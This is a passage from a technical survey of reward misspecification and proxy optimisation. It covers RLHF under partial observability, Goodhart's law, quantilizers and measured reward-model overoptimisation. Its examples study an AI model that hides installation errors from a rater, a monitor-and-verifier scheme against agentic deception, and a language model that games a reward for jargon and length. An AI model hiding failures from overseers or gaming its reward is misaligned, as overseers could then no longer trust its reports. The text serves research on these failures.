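and $\bar E^{+}(\pi)$ and $\bar E^{-}(\pi)$ are their averages over the histories that a policy produces. The policy that hides errors has an average overestimation error of 1.5, because half of its attempts fail and the rater values each of those 3 points too highly.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs, so the rater is more deceived and more pleased. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return J. The rater then gets a fairer picture of how well things are going, but the effort spent on informing her lowers the true return. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends her one hour a week with her adviser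 entirely on last week's work. The adviser learns more about that work, but they have no time to discuss what the student should do next.

Theorem 4.5 in the paper says that there is no other way for this kind of training to go wrong. Let π* be a policy that maximises J but not J_obs, and let $\hat\pi$ be one that maximises J_obs but not J. If observations are deterministic, then relative to π*, $\hat\pi$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any history, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error is the rater's estimate minus the true return, so on average

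$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^{+}(\pi) - \bar E^{-}(\pi).$$

Going from π* to $\hat\pi$ raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side goes up. Either the first term on the right must also go up, or the second must go down.

The same identity limits the utility loss. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that the change in the rater's error, J_obs − J, is at least as large as the loss. In the installation example, the error changes by 1.5 and the utility loss is 0.5.

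Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception that requires only that a system regularly cause false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Training can produce such behavior without the system intending or planning it. Overestimation by the rater also doesn't prove that training selected a worse option. In another of their examples, two options look alike to the rater. The first has the best outcome when it works, but the assistant's attempts at it usually fail, so the second is the better choice. Training selects the second, and the rater overestimates it because she thinks it may be the first.

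The theorem also applies when luck determines the starting state. In one case, an episode sometimes begins in a bad state that the rater can't tell from a good one, and the assistant can leave by either of two routes. The route with the higher return would reveal the bad start, so training selects the other. If the starting state is good but hard to recognise, training can select a detour that reveals it, even though the detour lowers the return.

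### Why a more suspicious rater may not help

In the last two columns of the table, an attempt to install CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, and the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, so she values a silent log at −4.4, and training selects the attempt with ordinary logging. The attempt will probably fail, but the log will show that no failure was hidden. This overjustification causes a utility loss of 3.5, seven times the loss from concealment in the first case.

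A less suspicious rater would not restore the right policy. For any h, hiding errors has a higher rated return than stopping, because it produces either the same silent log or a visible success. With r = 1 and a success probability of p, the difference is p(10 + 6h), which is positive for any p above zero. The correct value of h also depends on the assistant, since it is 0 for one that always stops and 1 for one that hides its failures. The factory owner had the same problem because her proxy depended only on output, so it favoured cutting maintenance whatever mix of plants her records covered.

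Putting the commands in the log would help. The rater would then know that no output after a command that discards errors means a failure, and her average would be exact for every policy. The commands are enough here because the assistant makes all its decisions before learning whether CUDA will install. If the assistant could check the computer first, it would have private information, like the factory manager with his inspection results, and the rater would also need to see what it had found.

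A second example, in which the assistant installs Python and then perhaps the NumPy package, shows both failures with the same true utilities. Success with NumPy is worth 5 more than stopping, and failure is worth 1 less. Ordinary logging reports only failures, so a quiet success looks the same as stopping. A detailed log proves that the installation worked, but the user dislikes having to read it, which costs 1. Each attempt succeeds half the time. Measured from the true return of stopping, the figures are as follows:

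| After installing Python, the assistant | True return | Rated return if she thinks silence means success with probability 90% | Rated return if she thinks so with probability 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries NumPy with ordinary logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Tries NumPy with detailed logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the rater is trusting, the assistant gets credit for work it never did and learns to stop, while if the rater is sceptical and wants proof, it learns to supply the detailed log. No level of trust leads to the best policy, ordinary logging, because stopping always gets a higher rated return. Stopping produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible failure.

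Lang and colleagues show that the rater can't always avoid this by answering differently, even if she ignores her best estimate and rewards whatever gets good results. In their example, an assistant chooses between three outcomes, *a*, *b* and *c*. The best is *c*, but no consistent way of answering leads training to select it. The rater can't tell *b* from *c*, and an attempt at *c* occasionally produces *a* instead. Training therefore selects *b* if her answers favour the look that *b* and *c* share, because *b* produces that look every time, and it selects *a* if her answers favour *a*.

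### Working back from the rater's choices

Part of the problem is that the program wrongly assumes the rater sees everything. If it instead had accurate information about what she saw and her exact belief B, it could learn B·G from her choices and try to infer G. The onlooker in the section on Wentworth was in a similar position relative to the agent, because many different utilities over hidden variables can produce the same proxy.

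Theorem 5.2 in the paper says how much remains undetermined. Two return functions lead to the same choices if and only if they differ by a constant plus some function G′ that the rater's belief averages to zero for every observation:

$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\,G'(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every } o$$

G′ must also be a possible return function, meaning a sum of rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such functions the *ambiguity* and write it ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **Γ** is the matrix that adds up rewards into returns. If the ambiguity contains only the zero function, the rater's choices determine the true return up to a constant.

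The CUDA example has a larger ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant arranged to discard errors, so only the average value of these two successes can be inferred from the rater's choices. If she thinks they are equally likely, the program can add any amount to the value of one and subtract it from the other without changing its prediction of any of her choices. When attempts succeed half the time, moving slightly more than 0.5 from the ordinary success to the one with errors discarded is enough to make hiding errors look like the best policy. More comparisons wouldn't rule this out. In another of the paper's examples, some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to policies even worse than those that maximise J_obs.

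The rater in the NumPy example also confuses two histories, but there is no ambiguity because returns add up state by state. She can recognise an assistant that does nothing, one that fails to install NumPy without Python, and one that installs Python and then visibly fails to install NumPy. The return of the third history minus that of the second plus that of the first equals the return of installing Python and stopping. The program can therefore calculate the value of stopping even though she never identifies it with certainty. If she values a silent log at 4.5 more than stopping and thinks it means success with probability 0.9, a quiet success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 more than stopping, which is correct.

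### Getting the belief slightly wrong

No designer will know a rater's belief exactly. Theorem 5.4 gives some reassurance when there is no ambiguity. If the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, the error in the inferred return is at most

$$\|\tilde G - G\| \le \rho\,\|G\|\,Q,$$

where Q is a fixed number that depends on the rater's true belief. The bound shrinks in proportion to ρ, and it implies a similar bound on the utility loss. But Q can be large if the averaging is hard to undo, and the NumPy example shows how much this matters.

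A program learns much less about an outcome from a rater who hardly believes that it happened. A sceptical rater, who thinks silence means success with probability 10%, values a silent log at only 0.5 more than stopping. Dividing by 0.1 gives the correct figure of 5. If the program were wrong by three percentage points and assumed 13%, it would get 3.85, which is less than the 4 that a success with detailed logging is worth, and it would select the detailed log again. With the trusting rater, the program could assume any probability above zero and still choose correctly, since dividing 4.5 by a number no greater than 1 never gives less than 4.5.

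### The experiments

Lang and colleagues tested the repair on both examples with a simulated rater. The program received the rater's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of histories, learned a reward for each state and computed the best policy for those rewards. They ran each version ten times and got the same policy each time.

| Example and rater | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF (utility loss) | RLHF with the rater's belief (utility loss) |
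|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, h = 50% | Ordinary logging | Hides errors (0.5) | Hides errors (0.5) |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, h = 90% | Stop | Ordinary logging (3.5) | Stops (0) |
| NumPy, trusting rater | Ordinary logging | Stops (2) | Ordinary logging (0) |
| NumPy, sceptical rater | Ordinary logging | Detailed logging (0.5) | Ordinary logging (0) |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four settings, as the theory predicts, and modelling the rater's belief fixed all but the first, where ambiguity remains. The theory also predicts ambiguity in the second, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result there to luck. They also varied the rater's beliefs and the penalties for hiding errors and for detailed logs. For CUDA, the policy learned by ordinary RLHF changed exactly where the theory predicted, and for NumPy it matched the predictions in all but four parameter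 settings.

These experiments confirm the algebra, but the simulated rater followed the assumed formula and the program had her belief matrix from the start, so they don't show how often real raters have such beliefs or how much modelling them would help in practice. For a person watching a real system, the matrix would need a probability for every possible history given each possible observation. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't form beliefs of this kind in complex environments, and that the beliefs they do form vary from person to person. These beliefs also depend on what raters expect of the system. A rater who discovers that an assistant has been hiding errors will interpret the next log that shows no errors differently, and a program that still uses her old beliefs will misinterpret her feedback.

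### Beliefs about features

A follow-up paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), replaces beliefs about whole histories with beliefs about *features*, the higher-level properties a person cares about. Someone watching the robot hand believes that it grasped the ball, without assigning probabilities to every possible position of its fingers. If the program had a model of this belief, it could take her approval as evidence that grasping is good, without concluding that hovering in front of the ball is good.

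Let λ(s) list how strongly each feature is present in a history, and let R give the value of each feature. The true return is the sum of the features' values weighted by their strengths. The rater's score for an observation is the same sum with her believed strengths ε(o) in place of the true ones:

$$G(s) = \sum_{\omega}\lambda_{\omega}(s)\,R_{\omega}, \qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o) = \sum_{\omega}\varepsilon_{\omega}(o)\,R_{\omega}$$

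Each score then gives an equation with the values R as unknowns. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if these equations determine the return of every possible history. This holds, in particular, if combinations of the believed strengths can reproduce every combination of features that can occur.

The CUDA example has four features: working drivers, working CUDA, a failed attempt and a hidden failure. Suppose h is 50% and the rater gives each log a numerical score. She gives a visible failure −5 without drivers and −4 with them, so drivers are worth 1. She gives drivers plus a successful installation 11, so CUDA is worth 10. She gives an empty log −3 and thinks it conceals a failure half the time, so a hidden failure must be worth −6, with −5 for the failure and −1 for hiding it. The program now has every value right and would no longer favour hiding errors. The scores determine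 these values only if we assume that the rater doesn't care about the instruction to discard errors when there are no errors to discard. Whoever chooses the list of features makes that assumption on her behalf. Most raters also give only comparisons, which reveal the differences between scores but not the scores themselves.

Nobody has a list of a person's features either, so Lang and Forré look for a weaker requirement. A belief model *covers* the true one if it can represent every combination of return function and feedback that the true one allows. A model that is both covering and complete can stand in for the true one, even if its features are different. It is enough that some linear translation turns its features into the person's and agrees with her beliefs about each observation. They suggest adapting the internal representations of large AI models to serve as such a model, since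 researchers already use linear maps to extract interpretable features from them. They don't test this proposal with experiments. It also brings back the pointers problem, because the person's features must have some counterpart inside the AI model.

### Other beliefs that can be wrong

A rater may see a whole conversation and still misjudge its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this problem from the one Lang and colleagues study, in which the user's utility depends only on the interaction itself. *RLHS* considers what a person decides to do after talking to the system and how well that turns out for her. The unobserved variable is then a future outcome, like the *Globe*'s three-year revenue, but the proxy is a person's forecast rather than an index fitted to old records.

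The learning program can also be wrong about the state. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a program that doesn't see the true state either. It estimates a belief state from a model learned from data, and uses rewards averaged over that belief state to explain people's choices. They prove a bound on the error in the learned reward, with separate terms for having too few comparisons and for having a wrong model. Collecting more comparisons shrinks only the first term, so a program with a wrong model can learn the wrong reward even with unlimited feedback.

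Their analysis also deals with errors that build up over time, since each belief state depends on the one before. The expected error in the belief after t steps is at most

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{t}}{1-\alpha}\,c,$$

where c depends on how wrong the model is and α on how quickly the world forgets its past. If α is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2c, however long the process runs. The bound requires α to be less than 1, which in turn requires that the same action taken in two different states lead to overlapping sets of next states. Software installation does not satisfy this. A computer with drivers and one without them can stay different indefinitely, so the bound gives no protection there. Zolnouri and Cayci say that their condition is sufficient, and it may be stricter than necessary.

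Lang and colleagues also mention two ways to avoid modelling the rater's beliefs. One is to combine many low-effort judgements based on partial observations with a few high-effort ones based on full observations. The other is to let the rater question the system about what it did, which works only if she can trust or check the answers.

Li and colleagues argue that belief models specified by hand do not carry over to open-ended language tasks, and they instead use another AI model to monitor the agent. The monitor checks the full record of the agent's actions for deception. A separate verifier checks the monitor's claims, and the agent loses reward for each claim the verifier confirms. In experiments on small language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, they report less deception than with the strongest alternatives they tested. They also prove that the agent will not deceive at equilibrium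 if the verifier is accurate enough and the penalty exceeds any gain the agent could get from the rater's limited view. Setting that penalty requires some idea of how large the gain could be.

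## Proxies whose error is known only as a distribution

A reward function learned from a limited number of comparisons contains errors that nobody can list one by one. Its designer may still know roughly how large they tend to be, as a teacher may know how far exam marks stray from what pupils understand. Let G, the *goal*, be the true utility of an option and M its measured score, so that M = G + error. The score is the observed variable and the error is the unobserved one. Integrating out the error gives

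$$V(m) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = m - \mathbb{E}[\text{error} \mid M=m].$$

Someone who optimises the proxy M directly is assuming that its average error is the same at every score. This is rarely true, because options tend to get high scores partly through errors in their favour.

### Shrinking a noisy score

Suppose G and the error are independent and both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with mean zero. Let

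$$k = \frac{\mathrm{var}(G)}{\mathrm{var}(G)+\mathrm{var}(\text{error})}$$

and split G into kM and a remainder, G − kM. Independence makes the covariance of G with M equal to var(G), so

$$\mathrm{cov}(G-kM,\,M) = \mathrm{var}(G) - k\,[\mathrm{var}(G)+\mathrm{var}(\text{error})] = 0.$$

For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence. Knowing M therefore gives no information about the remainder, whose average stays at zero, and

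$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = k\,m.$$

The averaged proxy pulls every score towards the overall mean, and pulls harder when the measurement is noisier. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*.

Suppose the factory owner is comparing two plans for her plant, and the true utilities of such plans have a variance of 1. A careful auditor gives the first plan a score of 3, with an error variance of 0.25. A salesman's rough estimate for the second is 4, with an error variance of 4. The averaged proxy gives

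$$\text{first plan: } \frac{1}{1+0.25}\times 3 = 2.4 \qquad\qquad \text{second plan: } \frac{1}{1+4}\times 4 = 0.8.$$

If she goes by the raw scores, she picks the second plan and loses 1.6 in expected utility.

If both estimates had the same error variance, k would be the same for both and the ranking would not change. She would choose the right plan but expect too much of it, a disappointment that decision analysts call the *optimizer's curse*. Overestimating the plan can still lead her to choose wrongly when she compares it with an option whose value she knows. With an error variance of 1, a score of 3 implies an expected value of only 1.5, so the plan should not replace an arrangement worth 2.

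Equal variances preserve the ranking here only because the distributions are normal. Suppose G is normal with a variance of 1, but the error is always +10 or −10, with equal probability. If one option scores 9 and another scores −8, G is almost certainly −1 for the first and 2 for the second, so the second is better despite its much lower score.

### Errors with heavy tails

*Goodhart's law* is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study what happens to the true goal as someone selects for ever higher proxy scores. They show that the law's strength depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

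Bayes' rule explains why. The probability of a goal value g, given a score m, is proportional to the prior probability of g times the probability of an error of exactly m − g. Suppose G is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and consider three kinds of error, each with a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Error distribution | Average goal at a score of 1.1 | At a score of 2 | At a score of 10 |
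|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exponential | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Power law (density falls as error⁻³·⁵) | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

Very large normal errors are so rare that an option with an extreme score probably needed as little help from error as possible, so higher scores keep pointing to better options. With an exponential error, the probability of m − g is proportional to

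$$e^{-\lambda(m-g)} = e^{-\lambda m}\,e^{\lambda g}.$$

The score appears only in the first factor, which is the same for every g and cancels. Above a score of 1, a higher score therefore gives no more information about g. With this power law, an error of 10 is still about 70% as likely as an error of 9, so a score of 10 does little to distinguish the best option from the worst. The average goal falls back towards 0.5, the value of an option picked at random.

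El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the exponential case a *weak* Goodhart's law, because further selection is useless, and the power-law case a *strong* one, because further selection does harm. They measure the effect by the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers. That correlation also tends to zero, very slowly, when goal and error are both normal, but selecting higher scores still improves the goal without limit. So a vanishing correlation doesn't by itself show a utility loss. They also consider power-law goals with a heavier tail than the error, for which the top scores reflect real merit and the correlation approaches 1.

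Their rule of thumb for errors with thick tails implies that if score and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% may already be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is very rough. In their example with a power-law goal, it would predict harm from about the top 1 in 256, but the harm began only at about the top 1 in 4 million.

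Maximising the average goal would prevent all of this harm if the designer knew the tail of the error distribution. In the last row of the table, the average goal reaches its peak of 0.96 at a score of about 1.07, so the designer would stop there. But ordinary data provide little information about tails, and the three errors in the table have the same standard deviation. A designer who wrongly assumed normal errors would estimate the average goal at a score of 10 to be almost 1, when it is 0.53.

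The Bayesian correction is trustworthy only if the prior gives some probability to the truth, a condition called *realizability*. This condition matters more under strong optimisation, because a system that searches for whatever looks best under a given prior will tend to find the options that the prior gets most wrong.

So far the error has been independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of G, but a thicker tail where G is lower. Extreme scores then come mostly from options with very low G, and the expected value of G among the top scorers falls without limit. Checking the mean and variance of the error at every value of G would not reveal the problem.

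One simulation compared 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content to a user. The user's tastes drift towards what she has already seen, and the proxy underestimated this drift. The proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the version with the highest proxy score achieved only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version, a loss of 98%. The model is far too simple to show how real recommendation systems behave, but it shows that selecting on a proxy can lose most of the achievable value even when the correlation is one that many people would find reassuring.

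### Errors that may go either way

Stuart Armstrong considers a designer who knows even less. In *All I know is Goodhart*, he writes the true utility as U = V + W, where V is a known proxy and W is whatever it gets wrong. Suppose an agent thinks that every possible W is exactly as likely as its opposite, −W. The two cancel in the average, and

$$\mathbb{E}[U] = V + \mathbb{E}[W] = V.$$

The agent has taken its uncertainty fully into account, and it maximises the proxy as blindly as before.

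This is consistent with shrinkage, because the two results assume symmetric errors at different points. In the shrinkage example, the normal errors were symmetric only before the measurement. Once the owner sees a high score, the error is more likely to have raised the score than lowered it, because she already knew that very good plans are rare. Armstrong assumes the errors are symmetric after V is known, which amounts to having no idea which true utilities are plausible. In the shrinkage formula, this corresponds to letting var(G) grow without limit, so that k approaches 1.

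He replies that people who worry about Goodhart's law do know something more. In his example, a nail factory's proxy counts straight pieces of metal and the true utility counts nails, so W is the number of nails minus the number of pieces. If W were reversed, the true utility would be twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants. People expect maximising the proxy to do harm, and this expectation breaks the symmetry.

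Let π₀ be a default policy, such as doing nothing, and π_V the policy that maximises V. If the default is truly better, then

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_0}[U] > \mathbb{E}^{\pi_V}[U],$$

and substituting V + W for U and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_0}[W]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi_V}[W] > \mathbb{E}^{\pi_V}[V]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi_0}[V] \ge 0.$$

If W satisfies this, −W cannot. The average of the remaining possibilities, W′, is generally not zero, and the agent maximises V + W′ instead of V. A more powerful agent can raise V further, which makes the right-hand side larger and rules out more possibilities.

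A reader replied to the essay that this may not restrict the agent much, since the agent can look for a different policy with the same kind of fault. Suppose doing nothing has a proxy value and a true utility of 0. Policy A has a proxy value of 10 and policy B has 9, and for each policy the error W is equally likely to be 20 or −20. The agent would choose A. If it learns that A is worse than doing nothing, it can infer that W is −20 for A. If B's error is independent of A's, B's expected utility is still 9, so the agent chooses B, which has a 50% chance of a true utility of −11. If the agent believes that B shares A's fault, it does nothing. Knowing that the proxy fails at its maximum therefore helps only to the extent that the agent also knows which other policies fail for the same reason.

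### A proxy that is right almost everywhere

A designer who has no distribution over errors might still be able to guarantee that they are rare. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study how useful this guarantee is. In their simplest model, the world has n possible states, and U and V both give each state a value between 0 and 1. Training ensures that V differs from U in at most a fraction β of the states.

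They define an *optimiser* broadly, as a rule that takes a target V, a starting distribution that gives every state nonzero probability, and a number k for optimising power, and returns a new distribution over states. When k = 0, the rule returns the starting distribution. Increasing k never lowers the expected value of V. As k goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on states where V is close to its maximum, and the expected value of V approaches that maximum. One example is the *Boltzmann optimiser*, which multiplies the starting probability of each state s by $e^{kV(s)}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

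A proxy is *catastrophic* if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution, the expected true utility tends to the lowest value that any state has. A proxy that ranks the worst state and a good state equally at the top is therefore not catastrophic, because some optimisers will choose the worst state but others will choose the good one. Cross and colleagues also define partial catastrophes, in which the expected true utility ends up at or below some chosen level.

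Theorem 4.1 assumes that people consider no state perfect, so U is below 1 everywhere, and that U varies between states. A catastrophic proxy then exists if and only if β is at least 1/n. If β is smaller, V must equal U in every state. Otherwise, V can equal U everywhere except in the worst state, which it gives a value of 1.

Theorem 4.2 gives a higher threshold if some states are perfect. Suppose N states have a true utility of exactly 1, and U takes at least three different values. A catastrophic proxy exists if and only if

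$$\beta \ge \frac{N+1}{n}.$$

For a proxy to rank the worst state highest, it must be wrong about every perfect state, since an optimiser could otherwise choose one, and about at least one more state. If 99 of 1,000 states were perfect, the designer could tolerate errors in up to 99 states, or 9.9%, without risking a total catastrophe.

In one example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. Each train can go straight or turn, and if both turn, they crash.

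| Outcome | True utility | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of four outcomes. With 20 switches, there would be more than a million outcomes, and the designer would have to get every one right to rule out a catastrophic proxy.

To see how the damage depends on optimising power, suppose the crash starts with a probability of 1% and the other outcomes with 33% each. The Boltzmann optimiser then gives these averages:

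| Optimising power k | Expected proxy value | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Moderate optimisation helps because it mostly shifts probability from the poor outcomes to the good one. But the proxy scores the crash 0.1 higher than the best outcome, so each unit of power multiplies the odds of a crash against that outcome by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. After 50 units, the odds have grown 148-fold. An error in a rare state hardly affects the average at first, but its rarity gives no protection once an optimiser moves probability towards whichever state scores highest. A designer who tested the system only up to k = 10 would see both columns rising.

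If the states form a continuous range instead of a finite list, a catastrophic proxy exists no matter how small the share of states with large errors and how small the errors allowed elsewhere. It can follow U closely except for a narrow spike at the worst state. Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that include everything people care about and always count more of it as better. These can still get the trade-offs wrong. For example, a restaurant's AI system whose proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

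These theorems show that bad proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call the spiked proxy unnatural. To estimate the likelihood, they would need a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce, which they don't have.

The answer could vary a lot with where the errors fall. Suppose a million states have true utilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The proxy gives random values between 0 and 1 to 1% of them, chosen at random, and is accurate for the rest. About 1,000 of the 10,000 wrong values will exceed 0.9, so the state that the proxy ranks highest is almost certainly one of the errors. Its expected true utility is 0.45, which is far above the worst possible outcome but no better than picking a state at random.

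### Sampling from the best actions

One response is to optimise less. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design by its researcher Jessica Taylor for cases where the utility function omits some of what the operators care about. Her example is a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. Her *quantilizer* picks at random from among the best actions instead of always taking the top one.

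It starts from a base distribution over actions that the designer trusts, such as the actions people usually take. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and samples from that part in the original proportions. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. For any cost c that is never negative, this implies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

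The bound doesn't require the designer to know which actions are harmful. In the world of a million states, sampling from the top 1% would give an average true utility of about 0.85, because roughly nine in ten of those states really are among the best.

In the railway example, the result depends heavily on q. If q is 34%, the system keeps the crash and the outcome in which both trains go straight. The probability of a crash is then 1/34, or about 3%, and the expected true utility is 0.87, higher than in any row of the previous table. If q is 10%, the probability of a crash is 10%, the most the bound allows, and the expected true utility is 0.81. If q is 1%, the trains always crash. Lowering q raises the expected proxy value each time, so a designer who watches only the proxy can't see that the true utility is falling.

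The bound also assumes that costs can't offset one another. Suppose half of the base actions have a cost of 100 and the other half have a cost of −100, so the average is zero. A quantilizer with q = 50% might choose only from the costly half. Someone also has to know that the average cost of the base distribution is small, which is difficult if that cost comes mainly from rare disasters. Repeated use weakens the guarantee. If a system quantilizes three decisions separately with q = 10%, some sequence of actions may become 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. If a quantilizer builds successors, nothing in its design ensures that they will be limited in the same way.

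### Measured overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how true reward changes as a language model optimises a learned proxy. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxies on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised each proxy by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

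Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original. These curves fitted the change in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{reinforcement learning}} = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, which delayed the decline. Penalising distance from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

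They also derive the shrinkage formula and use it to test whether the proxy is the gold score plus independent normal noise. If it were, the gold score would always rise with the proxy, only more slowly. The gold score fell, so the errors must have been of some other kind. They think the main cause was that optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, longer answers might always be better within the training data but not beyond it.

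The experiment used models from the GPT-3 family, and its exact curves may not apply to current systems. It also measured only how far the proxies differed from another reward model. Any mistakes human raters make because they see too little would add to that error.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the effect of optimising a proxy. When training maximises a proxy reward r minus a penalty λ times the divergence from the base model, the ideal result multiplies the base probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales. This is the Boltzmann optimiser with k = 1/λ. The resulting change in the true reward r* is

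$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(r^*,\ \frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{r/\lambda}]}\right).$$

The change is positive as long as the answers that gain weight are better than average. In the railway example, the change is 0.15 at k = 10 and −0.50 at k = 50. A designer who can score answers by their true reward can estimate the change from samples of the base model before any training. But the samples may not include a rare flaw. In the railway example, 50 samples would contain no crash 60% of the time.

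Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the gap between optimising the true reward and optimising the proxy grows as the errors get larger and the penalty gets weaker. Averaging the scores of several reward models shrinks this gap, under some assumptions, at a rate of one over the square root of the number of models, but it cannot remove an error that all the models share.

In a more recent experiment, described in *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The true reward, which a program could check, was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The researchers recorded it but did not use it in training. The proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

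The share of 320 test questions that the model answered correctly fell from 50% before training to 7.2% after. The model gave answers in the required form for 90% of questions before training and only 10.9% after, which explains almost all of the drop. The average true reward fell only from 0.10 to about 0.04, because a right answer counts as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and anything else as 0, and wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 3.7%. The apparent loss of utility therefore depends on whether a response that isn't in the required form counts as neutral or as a failure.

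The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), but the proxy rewarded responses longer than that. By the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so an answer at the end would often have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or just ran out of tokens. True reward also lacked the early rise that Gao and colleagues found. Their proxies were trained on comparisons that reflected the gold score, whereas this proxy left out correctness.

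## Leaving the unobserved variables out

Sahoo and Shenk's proxy gave no weight to whether an answer was correct. Dropping the unobserved variables in this way is the simplest reduction, and it needs no probability distribution over them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) find in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that a machine that optimises such a proxy for a long time in a world with limited resources tends to strip away whatever the proxy omits to raise what it includes, and that under some conditions the damage has no limit.

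### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each *attribute* that a person cares about. Her true utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, so more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The constraint function C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising one attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute i also has a lower bound bᵢ.

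The person cannot change the world herself. She gives a machine a proxy, which is any continuous and strictly increasing function of J of the L attributes, where J < L. The attributes in the proxy are the observed variables X. The others, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call *unmentioned* attributes, are the unobserved variables Y. The machine moves the world along a continuous path through feasible states, and the proxy approaches the highest value any feasible state allows. The person knows nothing else about the path.

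The model contains no uncertainty, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a state. A proxy is therefore exact if it ranks the feasible states in the same order as U.

### What happens to the unmentioned attributes

According to Theorem 1, if the path settles on a single state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there.

To prove it, suppose the machine had settled on a state in which some attribute missing from the proxy, say community well-being, was still above its lower bound. Lowering well-being slightly would leave the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on well-being, but it would reduce C and free some resources. Since C is continuous, the machine could use them to slightly increase an attribute that the proxy does include. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so the old one could not have maximized the proxy.

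Minimising an attribute is not always a mistake. Neth gives an example with two attributes, where the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. A unit of resources put into y always adds twice as much true utility as a unit put into x. The best state therefore has x at its lower bound, and maximising the proxy produces that state.

Theorem 2 identifies when optimisation does unlimited harm. Call optimisation *u-costly* if driving the proxy to its highest feasible value always brings true utility down to u or lower in the limit. (If the proxy only keeps returning towards its highest value without settling there, the definition requires true utility to keep returning to u or lower, or arbitrarily close to it.) The theorem concerns the set

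$$\{\,s : C(s)\le 0 \text{ and } U(s)\ge u\,\}.$$

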